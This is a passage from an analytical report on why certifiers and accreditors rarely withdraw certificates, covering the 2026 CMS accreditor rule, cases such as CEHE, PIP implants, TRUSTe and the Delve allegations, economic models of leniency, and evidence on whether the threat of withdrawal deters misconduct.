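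### What the 2026 rule changes

CMS (2026) listed facilities that keep their accreditation after termination from Medicare first among its concerns about accreditors. In 2024, the agency proposed that accreditors agree to revoke a facility's accreditation within five business days of learning that CMS had terminated it. The final rule was published on 16 June 2026 and takes effect a year later. MLO's *CMS Administrator Dr. Mehmet Oz* (2026) reports that the rule "imposes strict timelines for revoking accreditation" and makes it harder for terminated facilities to return to Medicare.

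A deadline of this kind would deal with the clearest failures to act, but it would have applied to at most 58 facilities in almost nine years. It would not have affected the other hospitals the Journal reported on, which had serious violations but stayed in Medicare.

The rule abolishes the 60-day checks, which are the best evidence of how well accreditors detect violations. It keeps only direct observation, in which government observers accompany the accreditor's surveyors and score how they work. The new measure is the share of required topics that the surveyors fail to examine, so a team that covers 75 of 100 topics scores 25%. In a pilot in 2018 and 2019, 11 hospital surveys averaged 10%.

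CMS and most commenters on the proposal preferred observation for two fair reasons. It spares hospitals a second full survey, and it compares both teams' judgments on the same day. But surveyors may be more careful when someone is watching, and a team can cover a topic and still miss what is wrong. CMS had worried that accreditors would send their best teams to observed surveys, and says it did not see this in the pilots. In the pilots, though, the accreditors knew in advance which surveys the government would observe. CMS wants future observations to be unannounced but says it may have to be flexible because they are hard to schedule. Complaint investigations will continue to turn up violations that accreditors missed, but they cannot replace a representative sample.

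### Three certificates that lasted too long

The three cases below are well known because they ended in scandal or disaster, so we can't use them to estimate how often certifiers fail. When a certifier finds a locked fire exit and has it opened, the case rarely becomes well known. The three cases do show who knew about a violation, what the certifier did, and who finally ended the certificate.

The **Center for Excellence in Higher Education (CEHE)** ran a chain of career colleges in the western United States, including CollegeAmerica and Independence University. The Accrediting Commission of Career Schools and Colleges (ACCSC) accredited them. The timeline comes from *How a College Accrediting Agency Failed To Protect Students*, a report by the Center for American Progress. The Center is an advocacy group that favours stricter regulation, but its report relies largely on ACCSC's own letters.

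| Date | What had come to light | What the accreditor did |
|---|---|---|
| From 2008 | Low graduation and employment rates at CollegeAmerica's Denver campus | Deferred decisions and required reports |
| 2012 | "Systemic" problems, by ACCSC's own account, and a state review of the college's authority to operate | Capped enrolment at Denver |
| May 2013 | Possible problems with recruitment, advertising and student results across the chain | Ordered every college to show cause why it should keep its accreditation |
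| November 2013 | A history of poor results at Denver | Lifted the order everywhere except Denver and its branches |
| 2014–2015 | Lawsuits by Colorado and the US Department of Justice over recruiting | Put Denver on probation, then lifted it after five months |
| September 2018 | 18 compliance problems, set out in 80 pages | Put the whole chain on probation |
| 2020 | A Colorado trial judge's ruling that the colleges had knowingly misled students | Extended the probation into 2021 |
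| April 2021 | No lasting improvement | Withdrew accreditation |

ACCSC raised concerns about the colleges more than 30 times in 13 years but failed to act, and the colleges received $1.8 billion in federal grants and loans during that time. Federal rules then gave a college at most two years to comply after its accreditor found a violation. But milder measures, such as extra reporting, often had no deadline, and ACCSC could lift a sanction when a college had improved without fully complying. ACCSC could therefore follow its own rules for years without having to withdraw accreditation. A regulation that took effect in 2020 extended the two-year limit to four years.

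ACCSC did end the accreditation itself, but late and under pressure. By then, Colorado had won its case at trial (an appeals court later sent it back), and CEHE was already closing most of its campuses. Only Independence University was still fully operating. The accreditor may have extended the last probation because withdrawal could have caused a sudden closure, which would have stranded students. But while it waited, the colleges kept enrolling students who would probably not graduate, as more than 60% of the chain's students never did.

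Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants across Europe with certificates from TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. European law requires such a certificate before a company can sell a high-risk medical device, so losing it would have stopped sales. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Its managers knew, and employees hid the evidence before the certifier's visits.

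TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. According to the European Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in a German patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland, the certifier did not examine PIP's business records or order tests of the implants. The patient argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved gel. The US Food and Drug Administration criticised PIP's manufacturing in 2000, although its letter concerned saline implants, and French surgeons later reported unusual numbers of ruptures. In March 2010 the French regulator inspected the factory, found the unapproved gel and took the implants off the market. By then around 300,000 women had received PIP implants.

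The regulator put a stop to the violation, and TÜV Rheinland's main failure was not detecting it. The Court of Justice made almost the same distinction between detecting and acting. It held that a certifier has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but must take all necessary steps once it has evidence that a device may not comply. Under that reading, a certifier that looks less closely finds less evidence, so it has to act less often. The judgment left liability to national law, and in 2021 a Paris appeals court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

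In August 2012, the Italian certifier RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers fire safety. A local partner had inspected the factory for RINA. On 11 September, a fire there killed more than 250 workers. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of arson, but locked exits and barred windows had trapped many of the workers.

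The factory's managers and workers knew about the exits. Its main customer, the German retailer KiK, said that auditors it had hired found fire safety defects in 2007 and reported them fixed by 2011. What the SA8000 inspectors knew is less clear. Managers can unlock a door for a visit, but bars on a window are hard to hide, so the inspectors either overlooked an obvious danger or saw it and passed the factory anyway. The fire came within weeks of the certificate's issue, well before any routine follow-up audit, so nobody withdrew it in time. Stricter withdrawal rules would have made no difference, because the mistake was granting the certificate.

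## Why would a certifier keep a client it should drop?

When a certifier withdraws a certificate, it soon loses the client's fees, may have to defend its decision before an appeal panel or a court, and may lose other clients to a more lenient certifier. If it leaves the certificate in place, most of the harm falls on relying parties. The certifier suffers only if someone later exposes the violation and asks who certified the client.

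### The certifier's calculation

A certifier that cares only about money will withdraw a certificate only if

p × S > F + L + M

On the left, S is what the certifier would lose in fines, damages and business if outsiders learned that it had vouched for a bad client, and p is the chance that they learn it. On the right, F is the profit the certifier would have earned from the client, L is the expected legal cost of withdrawing the certificate, and M is the profit it loses when other clients move to a less strict rival.

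Here is an example with invented numbers. A client brings in $20,000 of profit a year and would stay for another five years, so F is $100,000. There is a 20% chance that the client fights the withdrawal, which would cost the certifier $250,000, so L is $50,000. Two similar clients would leave for a more lenient rival, so M is $200,000. Withdrawal therefore costs $350,000. Keeping the client carries a 5% chance of a scandal that would cost $4 million, which is an expected cost of $200,000. Because this is less than the cost of withdrawal, the certifier keeps the client.

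| Invented case | Expected cost of keeping the client | Cost of withdrawing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $200,000 | $350,000 | Keep |
| Chance of exposure rises to 10% | $400,000 | $350,000 | Withdraw |
| No softer rival exists | $200,000 | $150,000 | Withdraw |
| Client pays ten times as much | $200,000 | $1,250,000 | Keep |

The certifier would do better to drop the client once the chance of exposure passes 8.75%, which is $350,000 divided by $4 million. The same is true if the softer rival disappears, even if nothing about the client or the certifier has changed. For the large client in the last row, the chance of exposure would have to exceed 31%. A scandal involving a large client would probably cost more too, but at a 5% chance of exposure it would have to cost more than $25 million to change the decision.

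The formula leaves out several things. Many auditors take pride in their work and would report a dangerous factory even if doing so hurt their employer. But the executives who decide may leave before a scandal breaks, so S can feel smaller to them than it is to the company. Withdrawing a certificate late can also embarrass the certifier, because people will ask why it approved the client the year before.

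### When reputation is enough

Clients pay for a certifier's credibility, so a certifier known for leniency should eventually lose their business. Economists have modelled when this threat is strong enough to keep a certifier honest.

Strausz (2005), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, studied a certifier that a seller can bribe to overstate a product's quality. The certifier refuses the bribe only if its future profits from honest work are worth more. In a simplified version of the argument, the certifier earns the same profit each year and values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. Its future profits are then worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + ... = 9 years' profit. If buyers always discover a false certificate and never trust the certifier again, it will refuse any bribe below that amount. If they discover only one false certificate in 20, it will refuse only bribes below 0.05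 × 9 years' profit, or about five months' profit.

Strausz concluded that honest certification requires high fees, sometimes higher than a monopolist would otherwise charge, because a certifier with thin profits has little to lose by cheating. Honest certification also favours large certifiers, because one with 1,000 clients risks all their fees when it cheats for one of them, much more than a certifier with ten clients would risk. In the model, honest certification is therefore a natural monopoly.

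Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the Raters*, asked the same question about credit rating agencies, which grade the risk that a borrower won't repay and usually charge the borrower for it. In their model, concern for its reputation keeps an agency honest only if it earns a large enough share of its income from something other than rating complex products. Once complex products become its main business, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates its ratings when its reputation is good enough. A trusted agency's ratings carry the most weight with investors, who are slow to suspect it. The model therefore predicts cycles in which an agency builds trust and then loses it by inflating its ratings.

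*The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, adds competition between agencies. Borrowers in the model can see what rating each agency would give and buy only the best one, and some investors take ratings at face value. The market can then work less well with competing agencies than with a monopoly, because a borrower who dislikes one agency's rating can go to another. Agencies also inflate ratings more during booms, when more investors are trusting and fewer loans fail.

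These results depend on the models' assumptions, and a large market share doesn't guarantee strictness. The Joint Commission accredited nearly 80% of American hospitals but rarely withdrew accreditation from those with serious violations. It was never a true monopoly, since hospitals could switch to another accreditor or to state inspection. But the more important reason for its leniency may be that it had little to fear from being exposed as lenient. Patients seldom choose a hospital by its accreditor, and Medicare kept accepting the Commission's judgment.

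### Competition from softer rivals

Car inspections provide the largest body of evidence on competition. New York requires vehicles to pass an emissions test at a licensed private garage. Garages have little room to compete on price, but they can attract drivers by being lenient, which is illegal. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed vehicles at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. New garages also appeared to use leniency to win their first customers.

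The most important finding here is that drivers whose cars fail are more likely to go to another garage next time. A garage in a busy area might pass more cars because its customers drive newer ones, but that wouldn't explain this loss of customers. In the formula, competition raises F because a failed customer can take the next year's business elsewhere.

Garages can be lenient without openly breaking the rules. In *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, Pierce and Snyder describe inspectors who retest a marginal car until it passes. Others commit fraud by testing a cleaner car in its place or diverting the exhaust away from the equipment. Pierce and Snyder also surveyed state websites and found that 27 states outsourced inspections to multiple private firms, while 11 ran their own facilities. Only one state had chosen a licensed private monopoly, the arrangement that works best in Strausz's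 model.

The effect may differ in size for factories or software firms. A driver can change garages without extra work, while a company that changes certifiers has to explain its systems to a new team. A certifier also has far more money at stake in one client than a garage has in one car.

Credit ratings are closer to certification in this respect, since a borrower may pay the same agency for many years. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the industry, until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used differences in Fitch's market share to study how the two older agencies responded. As Fitch grew, the older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became less closely related to the interest investors demanded, and worse at predicting which borrowers would default.

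If ratings had risen only because borrowers became safer, they should have predicted defaults about as well as before. The decline in accuracy therefore suggests leniency or less careful work, but it doesn't prove either, because Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were becoming harder to rate. Becker and Milbourn offer several possible explanations.

Raymond McDaniel, then chief executive of Moody's, described the same pressure to its board in 2007. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes his complaint that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends". In some sectors, he said, the market punished quality, because borrowers gave the work to whichever agency required the least protection against losses for its top rating. Choosing or changing certifiers to get a more lenient one is called certifier shopping.

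McDaniel also observed that investors don't want downgrades. Those who already own a bond lose money when its rating falls, although they would have wanted an honest rating before they bought it. Similarly, a manufacturer that has built its production around a certified supplier may not want to hear that the supplier has lost its certificate, and a student halfway through a degree has even more reason to want the college to keep its accreditation. The people a certificate is meant to protect may therefore put little pressure on the certifier to withdraw it.

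Certifier shopping can have an effect even if it is rare. In the invented example, two departing clients were enough to change the decision, and the certifier only has to expect them to leave. Shopping is also hard to observe from outside, since a company can also change certifiers because of price, a merger or a dislike of the old auditor. The federal aid ban on colleges that leave under a show cause order makes one form of shopping expensive, but a college can avoid the ban by leaving before its accreditor issues the order.

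### Who pays and who inspects

Large clothing, toy and electronics brands often hire auditors to check working conditions at the factories that supply them, but sometimes the factory pays for the audit. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, used this difference to study how the source of payment affects what auditors report. They analysed nearly 17,000 audits at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. One large company conducted all the audits, so differences between auditing companies can't explain the results.

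Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. The formula predicts this, because a supplier that pays can take its business elsewhere after a harsh report. However, buyers may choose to pay for audits at the factories that worry them most, and those factories may really have more violations. An experiment in Gujarat, India, described in a later chapter, deals with this problem by assigning auditors at random.

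Auditors also reported fewer violations when a member of the team had audited the same factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when everyone on it was a man. Short and colleagues give two reasons why familiarity might reduce the count. Returning auditors tend to recheck the problems they noticed last time, while a new team looks elsewhere. Returning auditors may also become friendly with the managers and start to share their views, and in the worst cases managers feel bold enough to offer a bribe.

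Friendliness can make inspectors lenient even when the firm pays them nothing. Short and colleagues cite research finding that government inspectors who deal with the same firms for years tend to give them the benefit of the doubt and impose milder penalties. Ending client payment would therefore remove only part of the problem, and a certifier would still have to rotate its auditors.

The study counts reported violations, and the true number is unknown. Experienced auditors could report fewer violations for a good reason. Earlier research on government inspectors found that new ones often cite everything because they lack the confidence to judge which violations are dangerous, while experienced ones let trivial matters go. In the supply-chain audits, though, the less experienced teams reported fewer violations. This suggests that they were missing some, and a wish to please the client explains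 the difference less easily.

A certifier that drops a client may lose more than audit fees. Other research that Short and colleagues review found that auditors were more lenient when they had lucrative opportunities to sell the same client other services. For a certifier that sells such services, F should include the profits from training, software or advice, which can be larger than those from the audit.

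### TRUSTe's privacy seals

A certifier can avoid difficult decisions about withdrawing certificates by not checking its clients closely, as TRUSTe's record illustrates. TRUSTe was an American company that sold privacy seals, small logos certifying that a website met certain standards for handling visitors' personal data.

Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* compared TRUSTe's list of certified sites with safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and unwanted software. It found that 5.4% of certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified ones. A difference remained among complex commercial sites, so the fact that shops ask for more personal information than hobby pages doesn't fully explain it.

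Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which a lax scheme attracts the wrong applicants. A well-known shop gains little from a privacy seal because its customers already trust it. A dubious site gains much more, since visitors have seen the same seal on honest sites. If the certifier checks applicants carefully, the dubious site won't get the seal. But Edelman points out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that a certifier paid only for the certificates it issues has little reason to write strict rules. A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and did not have the same problem, which suggests that adverse selection is avoidable.

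TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, stating that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both sides could be right, because a dubious site can rewrite its privacy policy to satisfy TRUSTe and still send more spam than the average site. SiteAdvisor also tested for different things than TRUSTe did, so a site could get a bad rating without violating TRUSTe's standard. Visitors who saw the seal probably didn't know how narrow that standard was.

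A certifier with a narrow standard also has fewer occasions to withdraw certificates. According to Datamation, critics noted that RealNetworks, Microsoft and Apple had all kept their TRUSTe certification after well-publicised privacy failures. Company officials replied that TRUSTe didn't handle cases involving software applications. One critic could not find this exception explained on its website.

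The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, later accused TRUSTe of failing to carry out more than 1,000 promised annual reviews of certified firms between 2006 and 2013, and of misrepresenting itself as a nonprofit (FTC, 2015). The FTC announced a settlement in November 2014 and made it final in March 2015. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to file detailed reports on some of its practices (*Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*, Los Angeles Times, 2014).

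TRUSTe said in its defence that the missed reviews were of clients with multiyear contracts and made up less than 10% of all reviews due. According to the news report *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014), the chief executive explained that 90% of these clients had two-year contracts, so TRUSTe reviewed them every other year. If so, the failure was smaller than the figure of 1,000 makes it seem. But TRUSTe had promised a yearly check, and a client that broke the rules soon after one review could display the seal for nearly two years before the next.

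The payment works out to less than $200 per missed review. A proper review could easily have cost more than that in staff time, so the settlement alone would hardly have made skipping reviews unprofitable. The bad publicity may have cost TRUSTe more, but the company survived and renamed itself TrustArc in 2017. Both p and S in the formula were small, since the settlement came about eight years after the first missed reviews and the penalty was mild.

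### The allegations against Delve

Delve is an American start-up that sells software to help companies prepare for security and privacy audits. In March 2026, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused it in *Delve* (2026) of faking evidence and of drafting conclusions for audit firms that approved them without proper checks. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) describes the writer as a former client. The founders deny the accusations and call them a smear campaign based on fabricated claims and data taken out of context.

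The accusations remain unproven. No court or regulator is known to have ruled on them, and press coverage mostly repeats what DeepDelver wrote. Established outlets support some of the surrounding facts, including that Delve parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. Inc. reported that several clients announced they were moving to rival platforms, and that Delve blamed the similarities between its clients' reports on standard industry templates. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, Delve also offered free re-audits, and its chief executive said the company had grown too fast and fallen short.

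Delve also argues that it issues no audit reports itself because independent auditors do, which is how the system is supposed to work. Most of the dispute concerns SOC 2, an accountant's report on how a company protects its customers' data, so there is no certificate to withdraw. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the reports turn out to be flawed, the legal risk may fall on the companies that relied on them.

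Official documents confirm a wider problem with such reports, though not the accusations against Delve. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for SOC 2, and other accountants periodically review the work of the firms that issue the reports. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), which doesn't name Delve, states that some audit firms rely too much on outside software platforms. Different clients can then end up with identical reports, risk assessments and sample sizes, which violates professional standards.

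A copied report can look good on its own, so reading one file won't reveal the problem. The AICPA therefore advises reviewers who see warning signs to pick several engagements, often about five, from different partners and compare them with one another and with earlier years. Its staff also planned, starting in June 2026, to contact the leaders of these reviews in advance. Such checks should raise the chance of exposure, p in the formula, at fairly low cost.

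Software platforms can also change the other side of the formula. An auditor that gets 50 clients through the same platform may fear that a harsh report on one will lose it the fees of all 50, because the platform could send its customers to a faster auditor. M then becomes very large even if no client looks for a softer auditor.

### Boards, lawsuits and stranded students

Some of the pressure to be lenient has little to do with fees. Federal law requires only one member of the public for every six members of a college accreditor's board, so people from accredited colleges can fill most of the seats. The main argument for having them is that they understand how colleges work. But they may also sympathise with a college in trouble, and they know their own college will come up for review in a few years. The effect is difficult to measure because few college accreditors have a different kind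 of board to compare with.

The threat of lawsuits mainly discourages certifiers from withdrawing certificates. A client that loses its certificate knows what it has lost and who is responsible, and it may have a contract and good lawyers. The people harmed by a certificate that lasted too long are often scattered, and many never learn that the certifier made a mistake. Even when they do, they have to show that the certifier owed them a legal duty. The women who received PIP's breast implants needed years of litigation in several countries to establish what TÜV Rheinland owed them.

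An accreditor that tries to withdraw accreditation can face a long lawsuit, as happened with City College of San Francisco. In July 2013, its accreditor announced that it would end the college's accreditation a year later, mainly over finances and governance. The city's attorney sued. A judge stopped the accreditor from completing the withdrawal during the case, and in 2015 he ruled that it had broken the law in how it reached the decision. The college never lost its accreditation, and in 2017 the same accreditor renewed it for seven years. Any accreditor considering a similar step against a large public college would have noticed the case. The threat of a lawsuit is also sometimes useful, since this one protected a college from an unfair procedure.

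Lawsuits can also make vouching for a bad client more expensive, most clearly in financial auditing. In August 2026, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss investors' claims against KPMG, which had audited Silicon Valley Bank before it failed (*In re SVB Financial Group Securities Litigation*). The order does not decide whether KPMG did anything wrong, but it means the firm still faces litigation more than three years after the bank's collapse. Few certifiers of factories or colleges face investors with such large losses and such a clear interest in suing.

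Withdrawing a certificate can also harm people who did nothing wrong. A college that loses federal student aid may close within weeks, and other colleges may not accept its students' credits. When a rural hospital closes, patients have to travel farther in an emergency. If a factory loses a certificate meant to protect its workers, its customers may buy elsewhere and those workers may lose their jobs.

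These harms are easier to see than the benefits. An official who closes a college will hear from its students the same day, but the people who would have enrolled the next year won't know they avoided a bad college. Delay also tends to make the problem worse. If a bad college keeps growing, closing it later will strand more students, so the argument against withdrawal gets stronger each year the accreditor puts it off.

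### The case for leniency

A certifier loses its influence over a client when it withdraws the certificate. It can no longer visit the client's sites, demand corrections or check that they were made, and in most industries the client may lawfully keep operating. A factory that loses a voluntary certificate for working conditions may sell to buyers who don't ask for one, and its fire exits may get worse. Mark Chassin made a version of this argument when he defended the Joint Commission by saying that its job is to help hospitals improve.

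Some of the evidence supports leniency. If TRUSTe's claim that every certified site first had to make changes is accurate, even a weak scheme corrected something. Leniency can also encourage honesty, because managers who expect to lose their certificate over one admitted fault will hide faults from the auditor. And withdrawal is a crude penalty for a large organisation. A hospital with a dangerous operating theatre may have an excellent maternity ward, and its patients would be better off if it fixed the theatre than if it lost its certificate.

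The argument depends on whether clients improve, which a certifier can check from its own records. Many of the hospitals in the Wall Street Journal's analysis committed further violations, and CEHE's colleges never improved for long. In such cases, another chance mostly gives the client more time. The argument is also weaker when a government inspector can take over. If a hospital loses its accreditation, for example, the state can inspect it instead.

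A certifier that is lenient for good reasons can look just like one that is protecting its income. To serve the public, a certifier should ignore its lost fees (F) and the clients who move to a rival (M), because these are mostly money that one certifier loses and another gains. It should count in full the harm to students, patients and workers, both from ending the certificate and from leaving it in place. A certifier that applied this test would sometimes keep a bad client, but it wouldn't be more lenient with clients that paid higher fees.

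A certifier can also be lenient with a client while telling the public about its faults. It can give a hospital six months to correct a serious fault and publish the fault on the day it finds it, so that patients and insurers can decide how much risk to accept. Publication might frighten some people away unnecessarily, and it would make clients more guarded with their auditors. But patients at Cooley Dickinson, which kept its full accreditation, never had the chance to weigh the risk for themselves.

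## Does the threat of withdrawal deter misconduct?

The threat of withdrawal probably deters little misconduct where certifiers rarely carry it out. But nobody seems to have measured its effect separately, because certification can change behaviour in several ways at once. Hospital patients are slightly less likely to die when inspectors are in the building, and an industry scheme that never expelled anyone attracted the more polluting companies. Neither finding shows how many violations the fear of losing a certificate prevents.

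### How large the loss has to be

A client that cares only about money will break a rule if this saves it more than the penalty it expects. The expected penalty from withdrawal is

d × w × V

Here d is the chance that the certifier detects the violation, w is the chance that it then withdraws the certificate, and V is what the client would lose if the certificate were withdrawn. Across many clients, w is the conditional withdrawal rate.

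Suppose a hypothetical factory can save $100,000 by skipping a safety requirement, and its auditors have a 50% chance of noticing. Let w be 1%, about the share of hospitals that lost accreditation in the Wall Street Journal's analysis. The expected penalty is then 0.5 × 0.01 × V, or 0.5% of V. The factory has a financial reason to comply only if losing the certificate would cost it more than $20 million, 200 times the saving.

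| Chance of detection | Chance of withdrawal once detected | Loss needed to outweigh a $100,000 saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | $100 million |
| 50% | 1% | $20 million |
| 100% | 1% | $10 million |
| 50% | 20% | $1 million |

Perfect detection only halves the loss needed to deter misconduct, because the certifier still lets the factory keep its certificate 99 times out of 100. Many clients could not lose $10 million because their whole business is worth less than that. For a factory worth $5 million, the expected penalty in the second row is at most $25,000, even if losing the certificate would force it to close.

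The formula leaves out penalties short of withdrawal. Suppose every detected violation also costs the factory $150,000 in repeat audits and lost orders. This adds $75,000 to the expected penalty, and the loss from withdrawal then has to exceed only $5 million. Deterrence also depends on how likely managers think withdrawal is, and many may not know how rarely their certifier withdraws certificates. A manager who thinks the rate is 20% will be far more careful than the true rate justifies, at least until they see a competitor break the rules and keep its certificate.

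### Joining, watching and fearing

Suppose certified factories have 20% fewer accidents than uncertified ones. Well-run factories may be more likely to apply, in which case the certificate has changed nothing. Managers may take more care while an auditor is on site. Or they may take care all year because they are afraid of losing the certificate. Only this last explanation involves the threat of withdrawal deterring misconduct.

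If the whole 20% difference exists because safer applicants join, abolishing the scheme would not cause more accidents. If it comes from members being watched, more frequent visits should help. Withdrawing more certificates would help only if members' fear of losing them plays a part. A scheme can also attract weaker applicants, as TRUSTe's privacy seals did, and it may then look useless even though it improves its members.

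### Hospitals in inspection weeks

The Joint Commission inspects each hospital every 18 to 36 months without announcing the date. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) used these visits to test whether inspections affect patients. It compared Medicare patients admitted during the inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before or after it, at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012.

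According to Healthcare Dive, 7.03% of patients admitted during inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks. The difference was largest at major teaching hospitals, where the rate was 5.93% in inspection weeks and 6.41% in other weeks. After adjustment, the difference at these hospitals was 0.38 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.74), so the true effect could be very small or about twice the estimate.

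Joining cannot explain this result, because the study compares each hospital with itself a few weeks earlier or later. Hospitals also probably did not turn away sick patients during the visit, since admissions did not change significantly. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that the improvement did not seem to come from the things inspectors concentrate on, such as infections caught in hospital. The researchers suspected that staff were more alert in general. In Harvard Chan School's *Patients’ chance of dying decreases during hospital inspections*, Barnett compared the effect to drivers slowing down when they see a police officer.

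Staff may be more careful during an inspection because an outsider is watching them or because the hospital could lose its accreditation if the inspection goes badly, and the two explanations are hard to separate here. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital patient mortality drops during Joint Commission surveys, study finds* quotes a passage from the study that describes the stakes of an inspection as high and lists loss of accreditation among them.

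But if fear of withdrawal does improve care, it seems to do so mainly during the visit, since mortality returned to its earlier level afterwards. Inspections last a week and take place every 18 to 36 months, so a patient has roughly a 1% chance of arriving during one. The formula helps to explain why the effect would be so brief. Inspectors can find a blocked fire exit or a missing record months after the mistake, but they will probably never learn that a tired doctor skipped a check between visits. For that kind of carelessness, d is close to zero in most weeks, so the size of the other two numbers hardly matters.

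The Joint Commission responded by urging hospitals to treat every week like inspection week, according to *Patient mortality drops during inspections* in Becker's Hospital Review. Year-round vigilance at major teaching hospitals might prevent an estimated 3,600 deaths, but the advice gives hospitals no new reason to follow it. An auditor who visits an AI developer for two weeks a year could have the same problem, because staff may follow safety procedures more closely during the visit.

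### Accredited and state-inspected hospitals

A longer-lasting effect of accreditation should show up in hospitals' results over a whole year. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that had chosen inspection by a state agency instead. The data covered 4.2 million Medicare admissions for 15 common medical conditions and six kinds of surgery.

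| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality and only slightly with fewer readmissions. The Joint Commission published a formal reply, which Porter summarises in *Biased Against Accredited Hospitals?*. Pellegrini (2019) made much the same case to surgeons in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*.

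The reply's main objection is that the two groups of hospitals are too different to compare. Of the state-inspected hospitals, 93% had fewer than 100 beds and none was a major teaching hospital. Large hospitals treat sicker patients, and Medicare's billing records don't show how ill a patient was on arrival. This is a serious problem because, although Lam and colleagues adjusted for hospital size, teaching status, and patients' age and other illnesses, no adjustment can reveal how large state-inspected hospitals perform when there are only four. Comparing only hospitals with fewer than 100 beds would have been more convincing, and there were enough of them to do so (1,216 accredited and 987 state-inspected).

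The objection about surgery is also fair. More than 80% of the operations at state-inspected hospitals were hip replacements, so the identical death rates are weak evidence about heart or lung surgery.

The Commission's own interpretation is weaker. It multiplied the difference in medical deaths, 0.4 percentage points, by about 3 million patients and announced that its hospitals had 12,000 fewer deaths. The study's confidence interval gives a range of 3,000 to 24,000. More importantly, the Commission dismissed the comparison as invalid, so it can't also use it to count lives saved. Richer hospitals may also be more likely to seek accreditation, which would make accreditation look better than it is.

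Lam and colleagues overstated their result too. Because they tested four main outcomes, they required a p-value below 0.0125 for each instead of the usual 0.05. The difference in medical deaths had a p-value of 0.03, so it missed their threshold. That leaves the question open rather than showing that accreditation makes no difference. Any benefit over state inspection is probably small, and this study can't show whether accreditation caused it.

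Even a perfect version of the study would not measure the effect of the threat of withdrawal, because both groups of hospitals face that threat. An accredited hospital can lose its accreditation, and a state-inspected hospital can lose Medicare's approval directly.

Differences between accreditors offer another weak test. DNV inspects hospitals every year, more often than the Joint Commission, and in fiscal 2021 it denied accreditation in a larger share of its surveys. If frequent visits and a more credible threat improved care, DNV's hospitals might have lower death rates. Kato and Zikos, in *Association between hospital accrediting agencies and hospital outcomes of care*, compared 2,764 hospitals under three accreditors and found few differences in outcomes. After they adjusted for hospital characteristics, the only remaining difference was a higher death rate from chronic lung disease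 at DNV's hospitals. But hospitals choose their accreditor, so those that chose DNV may have differed from the start.

The Joint Commission also classed 135 of 170 published articles with a statistical analysis (79%) as favourable to accreditation or certification. An independent review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, also found mostly positive results for patients, with 15 studies reporting a benefit, five reporting no benefit and none reporting overall harm. These counts make it less likely that accreditation is worthless, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from fear of losing accreditation, since a hospital may also improve because it spent a year preparing for its inspection.

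### A chemical industry scheme that expelled nobody

If withdrawal matters, a scheme that never uses it should perform badly. One such scheme is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's main trade association launched in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had collapsed after events such as the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt the scheme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices for preventing pollution, handling emergencies and similar tasks.

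The codes did not say how far a company had to reduce its pollution. Members assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check it. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox used companies' reports to the government to track toxic emissions at 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and counted a plant as dirty if it emitted more than predicted.

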